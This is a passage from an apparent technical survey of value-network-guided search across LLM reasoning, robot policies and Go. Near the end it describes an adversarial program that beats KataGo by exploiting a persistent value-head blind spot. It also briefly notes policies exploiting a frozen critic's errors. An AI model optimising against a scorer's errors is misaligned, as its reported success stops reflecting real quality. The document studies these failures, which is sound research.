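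The weights matter when the most common answer is wrong. If two responses, with values of 0.1 and 0.2, give one answer and a third, with a value of 0.9, gives another, a majority vote picks the first answer and a weighted vote picks the second.

Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found 4,096 best at every budget they compared. Accuracy fell with smaller blocks. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a PPO critic needed thousands of tokens before it was good at ranking attempts at the same problem.

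### How much the value network adds to a vote

The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 120 problems from four contests.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response | 19.4% |
| Majority vote of 256 | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote of 256 | 43.2% |
| Block search and weighted vote, budget of 256 | 45.7% |
| At least one of 256 responses correct | 63.9% |

(One version of the abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% as 64 generations. The results table says 256, and the published abstract leaves the figure out.)

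Search scores 26.3 points higher than a single response, but a majority vote without a value network accounts for 20.3 of those points. Weighting the votes by value adds 3.5 points, and choosing blocks by value adds another 2.5. That last gain is three problems out of 120, and repeated runs vary by a point or more, so it is weak evidence on its own that choosing blocks by value helps. A better test is to compare choosing blocks by value with choosing them at random, keeping the weighted vote in both cases. Choosing by value did better across budgets.

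Best-of-n with the value network as the scorer did worse than the weighted vote at every budget, and adding block search to it did not clearly help. A single response that the network overrates affects a weighted vote less than it affects best-of-n.

Wang and colleagues chose the network's checkpoint and tuned the search on the 2024 AIME, one of the four contests in the average. That should have favoured their method, but its gain over majority voting was smallest there (72.0% against 71.0%), so tuning can't explain the overall result.

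The training data seem to matter as much as the prefix labels. Two existing 7-billion-parameter process reward models, which score individual steps of a solution, reached 40.2% and 41.6% in the same search. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model trained only on pairs of finished solutions from the new dataset reached 42.3%. This was 2.6 points above majority voting, compared with 6.0 points for the value network.

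The advantage of search over majority voting also shrinks with stronger policies. For the 7-billion-parameter model with a budget of 128, search scored 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. For the 14-billion-parameter model with a budget of 64, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%, and search did worse than voting on the 2025 AIME, at 59.6% against 67.0%. The network estimates how well the smallest model would do from a partial solution, and a larger model may succeed with an approach that would fail for the smallest one.

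### What the guidance costs

Wang and colleagues estimate that the value network adds 0.024% to the arithmetic of generating text with the smallest model. But the estimate counts each of the four consultations as if the network processed a single token. To score a block, a separate network must process all of the block's tokens, so a value network as large as the policy needs about as much arithmetic as the policy. Guidance therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and adds about a tenth for the 14-billion one. The increase in time is proportionally much smaller, because the value network can process a completed block in parallel, while the policy has to write it token by token.

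By this count, the fair comparison for a guided search with 256 generations is a majority vote over about 512 responses. Wang and colleagues report that search matches majority voting with a much smaller budget, so correcting for this factor of two may not remove all of search's advantage.

Guided responses were also 12% shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens against 12,793 for unguided ones. Up to half of the unguided responses hit the length limit. The network learned to treat an unfinished response as a failure, so part of its contribution is predicting which line of reasoning will finish within the limit.

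### A document-search agent

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, applies the same method to an agent that answers questions by searching a document collection. Reinforcement learning on questions in the style of the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark raised the agent's score on that benchmark from 44.7% to 59.6%. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter value network on outputs from this finished policy. The loss is the cross-entropy above, except that it skips text returned by the search tool, which the policy did not write.

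At each step, the policy proposes two candidates for its next query, summary or final answer, and the program keeps the one with the higher value. The network evaluates each query before the tool runs it, so the value can't depend on the query's results. With 17 such searches in parallel and a weighted vote over their answers, the score rose to 70.4%, which is 25 more correct answers on the 230 test questions.

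The weighted vote beat both an unweighted vote and best-of-n. But all three variants used the value network to choose steps, so the comparison lacks the most important control, a vote over unguided runs. The nearest substitute is a version of the agent trained on two tasks, which produced 20 independent answers without a value network and then combined them itself. This raised its score from 58.5% to 69.5%, so most of the 10.8-point gain might have been available without a value network. It might also have been available with less computation, because 17 searches with two candidates per step generate about as much text as 34 ordinary runs.

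### Code, one line at a time

In Zhoubian and colleagues' version, VM-MCTS, an action is one line of code, and the reward is the share of test cases that the finished program passes. The frozen policy first runs a tree search on training problems, and the value network learns to predict the average reward found below each partial program. Since these averages are fractions, the network is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. On new problems, its values guide the tree search and then determine which finished program is chosen.

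The researchers trained value networks for the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, at different stages of reinforcement learning. ReST-GRPO is their variant of GRPO, in which some training attempts start partway through a good solution. Scores are on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Policy training | APPS-500, policy alone | APPS-500, with VM-MCTS | BigCodeBench, policy alone | BigCodeBench, with VM-MCTS |
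|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 47.1 |
| GRPO | 40.3 | 53.8 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| ReST-GRPO | 56.5 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 50.6 |

On APPS-500, the gain from the value network falls from 29.7 points to 13.5 and then to 7.7 as the policy improves. The best policy without search scores higher than the GRPO policy with search. On BigCodeBench, the gains are smaller and show no such trend.

Zhoubian and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons that gave both methods equal time, about 41.5 seconds per problem, with the same ReST-GRPO policy and value network. Choosing the best of 260 finished programs by value scored 61.9 on APPS-500, and tree search scored 64.2. So about 70% of tree search's gain over the policy alone came from judging finished programs, and the rest came from using the value network to guide the search through unfinished ones.

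Matching the value network to the policy made only a small difference. A value network trained for the original model scored 63.0 when it guided the ReST-GRPO policy, 1.2 points below the network trained for that policy.

### Whose judgement is it?

A value network trained on outcome labels may have information that the policy never received. The DeepSeek models in Wang and colleagues' main experiment had learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, with no reward for correct answers, while the value network learned from 2.5 million outcome labels.

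However, missing labels can't be the full explanation. Guided search also beat both kinds of voting with Wang and colleagues' PPO policy, which was trained with rewards for correct answers to problems from the same collection. In the coding experiments, the policies and value networks learned from the same 6,945 problems and their test cases. The agent in *KARL* had also trained on the success or failure of its own searches.

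In all these systems, though, the value network has its own parameters, and sometimes its own pretraining, so it may have learned things that the policy never represented. To investigate what the policy does represent, researchers can freeze it and train only a small readout, or probe, on its internal states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the policy. It learns the weights from outcome labels, but it can only use information that the policy has already computed.

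### Reading success from a robot policy

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tried this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies learn by imitation, without rewards. The researchers collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks. The value target was 0 throughout a failed attempt and, in a successful one, 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining, so it rose towards 1 at the end.

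They then fitted linear probes to predict these targets from the internal states of several networks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the targets that a probe accounts for.

| Source of the features | New attempts at familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, an image network | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, an image and text network | 0.67 | 0.51 |
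| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Position of the robot's own body | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |

To rule out the possibility that the Pi0.5 probe was only recognising easy tasks or counting steps, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of moments from the same task and the same time step. The probe scored the correct moment higher in 94% of pairs, compared with 50% when they shuffled the labels.

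The results for DINOv2 and CLIP make it doubtful that this is the policy's own knowledge. Neither network controls a robot, yet their features predict success almost as well. The most predictive features in Pi0.5 also come from its image encoder, not from a later stage closer to the choice of action. Much of the information seems to be available from any good image network once a probe is trained on labelled examples. Changing the written instruction had little consistent effect on the probe's score. In one test, the original instruction scored higher than a wrong one in only 53.7% of pairs.

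Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to choose actions. Pi0.5 sampled 16 candidate movements, a simulator played out the first five actions of each, and the probe scored the resulting scene. If any candidate completed the task in the simulator, the program picked among those by probe score. Otherwise it put the simulator's reward and the probe score on a common scale and added them. The controls were greedy decoding and a random choice among 16 candidates.

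| Task | Attempts per method | Greedy | Random | Value-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, main run | 450 | 31.11% | 36.89% | 42.44% |
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

About half of the 11.3-point gain over greedy decoding comes from replacing the greedy action with a random sample, which doesn't use the value network. The remaining 5.6 points have a p-value of 0.061, so they could be due to chance. The differences on the push plate and wine rack tasks are clearer (p = 0.003 and 0.026). However, Zhang and colleagues ran extra attempts on those two tasks but not on the drawer task, and if they chose them because of the first results, these p-values are too low.

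The result is also hard to attribute to the probe alone, because the selector used a simulator to predict which short movements would succeed and what reward they would earn, and the random control did not. The main comparison does not include the same selector without the probe, which would separate the probe's contribution from the simulator's. Guided selection took about twice as long as random selection and more than 20 times as long as greedy decoding.

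### A value readout inside tree search

In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) avoided the simulator problem by giving the baseline and the new method the same simulator. The baseline, VLAPS, is a tree search that uses a frozen robot policy called Octo to propose movements but has no value estimates. V-VLAPS adds a small network of 2.4 million parameters, which takes Octo's last internal layer as input and predicts a discounted return similar to Zhang and colleagues' target. The search adds this prediction to each candidate movement's score and is otherwise unchanged.

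Octo alone succeeded in 60.2% of attempts across five groups of simulated tasks, with 100 attempts per group. With search limited to 600 seconds per attempt, VLAPS and V-VLAPS both reached 87.4%. With 1,800 seconds, they reached 88.4% and 91.6% respectively. Searching in a simulator therefore added about 27 points at the shorter limit, where the value readout added nothing. At the longer limit, the readout added 3.2 points, which is 16 attempts out of 500 and less than twice the standard error. On the task where the readout helped most, the researchers doubled the number of starting positions to 20, and V-VLAPS succeeded from 17 of them and VLAPS from 13.

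At the shorter limit, the search often spent all its time on the first decision, as it did in 13 of V-VLAPS's 15 failures on the three hardest tasks of one group. The values of the candidate movements in those runs all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, so they could hardly affect the choice. Ren and colleagues attribute this to every candidate still being far from completing the task. But with a discount of 0.99 per step, a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37, and the value falls to 0.02 only at about 390 steps. More likely, the readout predicted that Octo would fail whatever movement came first. An estimate of the policy's own prospects gives the search little guidance in situations where the policy nearly always fails.

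Ren and colleagues did not test a readout trained on shuffled targets or one with random weights, so some of the gain at the longer limit could come from a change in how the search explores, which even uninformative values could cause.

### Hidden states of language models

Probes can also predict whether a language model will succeed, sometimes before it has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits linear probes to a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Using their predictions to decide how to handle each question, which is called routing, gives results close to those of a router given the outcomes in advance. The signal is weaker when models reason at length. These probes can't help choose between several attempts at a question, because all the attempts start from the same state and get the same score.

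*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests prediction slightly later, after eight tokens of reasoning. A probe at that point predicts the final result with an AUC more than 0.21 above the 0.59 achieved by combining the text's length with the model's uncertainty about the next token. The paper suggests that on hard problems Qwen3-8B often detects that its reasoning is failing but cannot correct it. However, eight tokens contain very little reasoning, so the probe may mainly detect that the problem is hard. The study did not test whether acting on the prediction improves the answers.

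Tool use provides evidence that a model's state contains information its choices don't express. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) applies a linear probe to the state just before the model fills in a parameter of a tool call, such as a date or a file name, to predict whether the value will be correct. The probe's AUC is between 0.93 and 0.99 across model sizes, always higher than that of the model's own log-probability. The probe is specific to one dataset, model and sampling temperature, and its accuracy drops elsewhere. The method also uses the probe to rerank sampled candidates, but it can only distinguish candidates whose text before the parameter differs, because otherwise their states are identical.

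*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether choosing answers by a model's hidden states improves results. The model, which passes its input through the same layers several times, wrote four answers to each question, and a probe on its hidden states picked one. On 39 test questions with both correct and incorrect answers among the four, the probe picked a correct one 34 times, while random choice would average 23.0. But a selector that used only surface features picked a correct one 35 times. Those features included the answer's length, whether it contained a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit.

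On a second set of 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times, the surface selector 24 times, and random choice would have averaged 20.7. The difference between the probe and the surface selector is too small to interpret with so few questions. Value-guided search on long reasoning needs the same control. Wang and colleagues compared their network with votes, reward models and random blocks, but not with a rule that prefers responses likely to finish, even though up to half of their policy's responses reached the length limit before finishing.

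## How value errors limit search

Value-guided search compares alternatives, such as two next tokens, two blocks of reasoning or two moves. A value network can be accurate on average and still rank them badly. There is direct evidence that PPO's critics rank alternatives badly on reasoning tasks.

### Ranking the next step

VinePPO (2024), which introduced a variant of PPO with the same name, tested critics from ordinary PPO runs on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The policies were language models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The test starts from a partly written solution and samples several different next steps from the policy. The policy then writes many fresh continuations, or rollouts, from each step, and the share that reach the correct answer serves as the step's true value. A good critic should rate the step with the highest true value above the others,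 but these critics identified it barely more often than random choice would.

The test is hard because most steps in the MATH solutions hardly changed the chance of success. If one step leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and another 52%, even 100 rollouts from each will often rank them wrongly, since each estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Misranking such close steps does little harm to a search, but the critics also failed to separate promising steps from unproductive ones, which a search needs to do.

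During training, VinePPO drops the critic and estimates values from rollouts started at intermediate steps. It beat PPO on both datasets, with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less time. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that the extra rollouts need a lot of computation as responses get longer.

The result is compatible with the gains from value-guided search on contest problems, where the value network compared blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of single steps and was trained on a fixed policy.

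### Flat values

Li, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with PPO and compared the critic's values with rollout estimates at many points along the same responses. The rollout estimates often jumped between neighbouring steps, while the critic's predicted changes clustered near zero and sometimes had the wrong sign. *TPPO* (2026) also shows examples of PPO critics predicting a rise where rollouts indicate a fall, or the reverse.

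Some of the jumps must be sampling noise, since two rollout estimates differ a little even when the true values are equal. But the same flattening appeared in FrozenLake, a simple game where an agent crosses a grid with holes and the true values are available for comparison. As the researchers enlarged the grid without changing the training, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate.

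Li, Yan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. With a reward R of 0 or 1 at the end, no KL penalty and no discounting, every token in a response has the same target, R. If v₁, …, v_T are the critic's values along the response and v̄ is their mean, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the values within the response, so the loss penalises any change in value from one token to the next. For a correct response, values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, while four values of 0.5 give 0.25.

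This can't be the whole cause, because averaging the loss over enough responses removes the penalty from the comparison. Suppose a solution starts with a 50% chance of success, and its next step raises that to 90% or lowers it to 10%, equally often. A critic that outputs the true values has an average loss of 0.17, while one that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. Unlimited data would therefore favour the true values. In practice, the critic is rarely trained on the same long prefix twice, and a network that has to generalise from single outcomes can easily learn flat values.

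The second cause that Li, Yan and colleagues identify is repetition. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so they have similar internal representations and push the critic's parameters in similar directions. A response of several thousand tokens therefore provides far fewer distinct training signals than tokens. Over training, the critic got better at telling correct responses from wrong ones, but its values varied less within each response. This helps explain how a critic can judge whole answers accurately yet fail to rank next steps.

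Critics may also lack the capacity to compute the values. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success rate of one frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They used ten random seeds for each size and checked the predictions against rollouts. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. Since the policy was frozen, the errors can't come only from having to track a changing policy.

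The theoretical explanation is that a standard critic computes its value in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Some value functions need more sequential computation than such a pass is thought to allow, however wide the network is. The argument concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't prove that the values of ordinary mathematical solutions are this hard to compute. The flat scaling results are more persuasive.

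### Repairing critics for long reasoning

PPO can fail completely on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that responses became shorter soon after training began and that scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, fell at the same time. They traced the collapse to two errors in the critic.

One value error comes from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which gives unfinished responses lower scores the earlier they stop. The copied critic's values therefore rise along the response, which makes every token look like an improvement. Early tokens get the largest advantages because the values after them have the most left to rise, so training favours them over the later tokens of a long solution. Yuan and colleagues fixed this by freezing the policy and training the critic on its responses before PPO started. After 100 steps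 of PPO, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of this pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

The other error comes from generalized advantage estimation, which multiplies the weight of each later token by a factor λ, usually 0.95. A reward 100 tokens away therefore has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and the critic's targets for early tokens come almost entirely from its own estimates for later tokens. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learns from the actual outcome, and kept a lower λ for the policy. With both errors fixed, the score rose from 5.6% for plain PPO to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

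In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept these repairs and added five others. One sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05·l), where l is the response length, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and removed each change in turn.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
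| VAPO without the length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| DAPO, a method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Removing any of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The two repairs to the critic's own learning therefore mattered most, and removing either one made VAPO score lower than the method that has no critic.

These scores measure the trained policy and are only weak evidence of whether the critic can now choose between two steps. Li, Yan and colleagues did check their critic directly. Their method applies the value loss to only three well-separated tokens per response. Compared with ordinary PPO, it reduced the critic's squared error against rollouts by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, and it also improved the policy. *TPPO* instead has the network output one number per token. The critic adds each number to a running total and converts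 the total into a probability, so each output represents a change in value, which ordinary critics get wrong.

Shan and colleagues' critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. Even GPT-5 estimated values poorly without enough information about the policy. The reasoning critic had lower errors than standard critics and ranked candidate actions more reliably, and training with it produced a better policy. Its drawbacks for search are that it must write a separate analysis of every candidate and that it scores in whole numbers from 0 to 10, so steps with success rates of 58% and 62% would both get a 6.

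By late 2026, large language models were also being trained with critics again. *S3AC* (2026) identifies two further obstacles: an untrained policy produces few long, correct responses to learn from, and early updates can come mostly from the critic's new, randomly initialised output layer. With the paper's fixes, training with a critic beat a variant of GRPO on all seven benchmarks for a 35-billion-parameter model and on all five for a 397-billion-parameter model.

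### Why a poor critic can still train a policy

Li, Yan and colleagues found the critic flat, but PPO training with it still raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.8% to 70.2% on MATH500 and from 4.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024. The way PPO uses the critic explains how a flat critic could still help train a much better policy.

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and they lead to success 60% and 50% of the time. The true value before the choice is 0.55. With λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the critic's value V, and the average push on the first token's score is

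0.5 · 0.5 · (0.6 − V) − 0.5 · 0.5 · (0.5 − V) = 0.025

The value estimate V cancels out of PPO's average update, so training still moves towards the better token when the critic outputs 0.2 instead of 0.55. The error only adds noise, raising the variance by 50%, so the same precision takes 50% more samples. Even with a perfect V, the noise in a single sample is about ten times the size of the signal, but PPO averages over thousands of samples, and the real outcomes show which token is better.

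To choose between two tokens, a search needs the critic to value the text with each token separately. A critic that outputs 0.55 for both cannot guide the choice, even though it would be almost ideal for training. If the true values differ by 0.1 and a critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, it prefers the worse token 24% of the time. Evaluating the same text again does not help, because the network returns the same value.

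A baseline only has to reduce noise, so one that takes little compute may be enough. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts the baseline from hidden states the policy has already computed, so it avoids training a second large network.

Training tolerates value errors less well when λ is below 1, because the estimated return then includes the values of later tokens, and errors in those values bias the policy's updates. Yuan and colleagues derive that an arbitrary value function adds no bias, but their derivation removes only the value subtracted at the current token. In their own experiments, the bias shortened responses. Setting the policy's λ to 1 would remove it, but this scored lower than 0.99 (29.4% against 41.9%) because the updates became noisier.

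The usual ways of checking a value network can also miss the difference. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated and carry no information. If a robot succeeds in half its attempts, a network that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated, but it cannot tell a good movement from a bad one. They split the average squared error into a part for calibration and a part for how well the predictions separate successes from failures. A search needs that separation, particularly among options available from the same state. Their own predictor provided enough of it to raise the success rate by 15% when it chose among movements sampled from OpenVLA, a robot policy.

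### Selecting the overrated option

Search makes value errors worse because it favors options with high estimates, which are more likely to be overestimates. Suppose ten options are equally good and the value network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The option with the highest estimate is then overrated by 1.54σ on average.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
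|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

If all the options are worth 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the best of 50 will look as if it were worth about 0.72.

If all the options are equally good, the overestimate is harmless because it can't lead to a worse choice. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the option with the highest estimate out of ten appears 0.17 better than average but is really 0.03 better. With 50 options, the apparent gain is 0.25 and the real gain is 0.05. Searching more widely still helps, but about four fifths of the apparent gain is error. A system that reports its own estimated values will therefore greatly overstate its progress.

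Under these assumptions, more options never make the choice worse, so the assumptions cannot explain why the block-moving robot did worse with 32 samples than with four. Performance falls only if errors are larger for bad options. Suppose 95% of candidates are worth 0.5 and rated correctly, while the other 5% are worth 0.1 but rated 0.9. A random choice is worth 0.48 on average. Choosing the highest-rated of four candidates gives an average of 0.43, and choosing from 32 gives only 0.18, because a sample of 32 will probably contain at least one overrated candidate. Such errors are most likely for unusual actions and odd continuations.

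Training a policy to maximise a fixed value network also finds the network's errors, but more slowly than search does. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues used a frozen PPO critic's value as a continuous reward. The policy at first outperformed one trained by PPO on real outcomes, then lost that advantage. The critic evidently had useful information that the policy had not learned, but further training led the policy to exploit the critic's errors.

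Tree search can reduce some errors by averaging many evaluations below each candidate. If 16 evaluations had independent errors, their average would have a quarter of the error of a single evaluation. However, evaluations from the same branch are rarely independent, because their texts share the same earlier tokens.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model lists tree search among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The team divided solutions into steps and ran MCTS over them, guided by a trained value model. Text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess, so they limited how far the search could expand each node, but this tended to trap the search in local optima. The value model guided every step, so its quality directly affected the text, and they found it hard to train one that was sufficiently fine-grained. They found that search could still improve answers when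 the value model had been trained beforehand, but they could not get the system to keep improving through its own searches.

### Small errors over a long text

A text requires hundreds or thousands of choices, and errors too small to matter at one token can add up. The one-step bound of 2ε per decision gives the worst case for reward. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse a related problem, in which the goal is to sample from a particular distribution:

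π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · τ(y)

The target policy π* samples a complete text y with probability proportional to π_ref(y)τ(y), where π_ref is the base model and τ(y) is a weight that is larger for better texts. If τ = exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, π* is the best policy under that penalty. If τ is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for others, π* is the base model restricted to acceptable texts. The value V of a partial text is the average of τ over the base model's completions of it. If V is exact, choosing each next token with probability proportional to its probability under π_ref times the value of the text including that token samples from π* exactly.

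Their first example has three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, which the base model uses equally often, and the only rule is to avoid *c*. The target distribution is therefore random strings of *a* and *b*. The learned value function is exact except that it overrates any text ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, guided sampling picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

After 100 tokens, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. After 2,500 tokens it is about 0.77. The distance grows roughly as ε√H, where H is the length in tokens, until it approaches 1. All the texts are still valid, because any text containing c has a value of zero, so the error matters here only if the texts must be a representative sample of the valid ones.

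The second example does lose reward. Each token is 0 or 1, and the reward is the share of ones. The target policy chooses 1 about 73% of the time. After each token, the value function outputs the true value of the text before that token, so both candidates for the next token get the same value and the guidance has no effect. The sampler chooses 1 half the time, like the base model, although no value is wrong by more than a factor of two.

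### Sampling with backtracking

In that example the late value is still useful, because one token later it indicates whether the previous choice was good. Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB, uses this information by sometimes deleting the last token. It treats partial texts as nodes of a tree and takes a random walk through the tree.

1. Begin with the empty text.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its probability under the base model times the estimated value of the text with that token added.
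3. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text.
4. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

A finished text can only stay as it is or lose its last token, and the empty text has nothing to delete. In the example with the late values, when VGB moves from a point partway through a text, it deletes the last token 65% of the time if that token is a 0, but only 41% of the time if it is a 1. This recovers a preference for ones that ordinary guided sampling misses.

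The deletion weight also makes errors in the middle of a text cancel. If the value function overrates a partial text, VGB enters it too often but also leaves it by deletion too often, in the same proportion. If VGB can check the true τ of finished texts, then in the long run it visits them in exactly the proportions of π*, and errors in the values of partial texts affect only how long this takes.

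When the values are exact, the weight of deleting a token equals the total weight of adding one, so the text is as likely to shrink as to grow. Such a random walk needs on the order of H² steps to reach a length of H tokens, or about a million steps for 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that roughly H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps suffice if no value is wrong by more than a factor of 1 + ε. Because the walk may stop at an unfinished text and have to start again, the total is about H³ steps. A modification reduces this to about H².

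Their second guarantee covers value functions that are accurate on average over texts from π*, and it does not require the true τ. It is much weaker, because the number of steps grows as H⁵ and the sampler only guarantees that most texts from the target distribution don't become too rare. For 32 tokens and an average error factor of two, it guarantees that 90% of the target's texts become at most about 61,000 times less likely. Best-of-n selection can then turn this coverage into high reward. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that some more familiar measures of accuracy, including a small squared error in the log-scale values, are not enough for any efficient algorithm. A low training loss therefore does not ensure that a value network can guide a long text.

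The experiments used short tasks and small networks. On the a, b and c task with trained values, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than ordinary guided sampling, and its lead grew with length. In another task, the researchers trained a small language model on 32-token strings of nested brackets and gave it openings unlike most of its training data. They compared VGB with methods that select among blocks of tokens, using many block sizes and up to 32 candidates. No setting of those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety of completions.

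The results with an ordinary language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, were mixed. The model wrote test cases for a Python function, and the researchers compared its outputs with the target distribution. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for ordinary guided sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The types of objects in the test cases and the share of distinct test cases were about the same for both methods. In another task, the model wrote sentences without the letter "e", and a simple rule replaced the trained value network. A judge model rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

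VGB generally needed more computation. The version in the experiments also stops at the first finished text instead of running for the prescribed number of steps, which saves time but can bias the results. None of the tasks involved long reasoning, so VGB has not yet been tested with the flat critics that PPO produces there.

### Positions that KataGo misjudges

Backtracking and deeper search can correct an error only if later values reveal it. KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a policy, a value head and tree search, has errors that persist until it is nearly too late. In 2022, a group led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an adversarial program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary.

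The adversary's most effective strategy lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around an enemy group, then gradually surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays close to 100% until shortly before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. A human expert learned the strategy and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

More search helped surprisingly little. KataGo lost almost every game without search, and it still lost about 70% of games with ten million visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. The search evaluates future positions with the same value head, which makes the same mistake as long as the ring is still on the board. Averaging these evaluations therefore doesn't remove the error. The search has to reach the capture to correct it, and the policy has to propose the moves that lead there,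 so part of the failure may lie with the policy.

In a 2024 follow-up, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-constructed positions with such rings, trained it over repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

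## Training the policy on what value-guided search finds

Value-guided search requires extra computation at every move or token. Training the policy to make the same choices without searching can remove some of this computation. AlphaZero does this throughout its training. It repeatedly plays games using search, trains the policy to imitate the search, and trains the value network on the resulting games.

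### One cycle in one position

Suppose a chess position has three sensible moves, A, B and C. The policy strongly prefers A, but B leads to a better position. The table shows two searches of 100 simulations each, using the PUCT rule with c = 1. For simplicity, each move's value stays fixed throughout, and the policy learns its training target exactly.

| Move | Policy before | Value | Visits | Policy after | Visits in the next search |
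|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.21 | 5 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 77 | 0.77 | 95 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |

The first four simulations go to A. The fifth goes to B and returns a higher value, so B gets most of the visits from then on. Each move's share of the visits becomes the policy's new target. Sampling from the old policy gave an average value of 0.15, and sampling from the new one gives 0.33. After the second search, the average would be 0.385, close to the 0.40 from always playing B.

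Training also changes the value network. If its estimate for this position was 0.15, training raises it, because the new games will average 0.33. The opponent's move that led here now looks worse, which changes the search one move earlier. Improvements therefore spread backwards from positions near the end of the game.

A real network moves only a little towards each target. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small AlphaZero-style program that went through 3.25 million games in two and a half days on eight graphics processors, with search increasing from 300 to 600 visits per move during training. Braun also tried giving less search to positions where the predicted benefit was small. The resulting targets matched deep search more closely than targets from uniform search with similar compute, yet the program trained on them ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker.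 Braun suggests that many of the targets were so close to the network's existing predictions that it learned little from them.

The cycle can miss a good move that the policy rates as unlikely. Once move C's probability has fallen to 0.02, the search would need about 480 simulations to try it even once, so a search of 100 simulations would miss it even if its true value were 0.9. AlphaZero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root. Trudeau and Bowling point out that the noise also weakens play in the training games, which slows improvement.

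### When search must improve the policy

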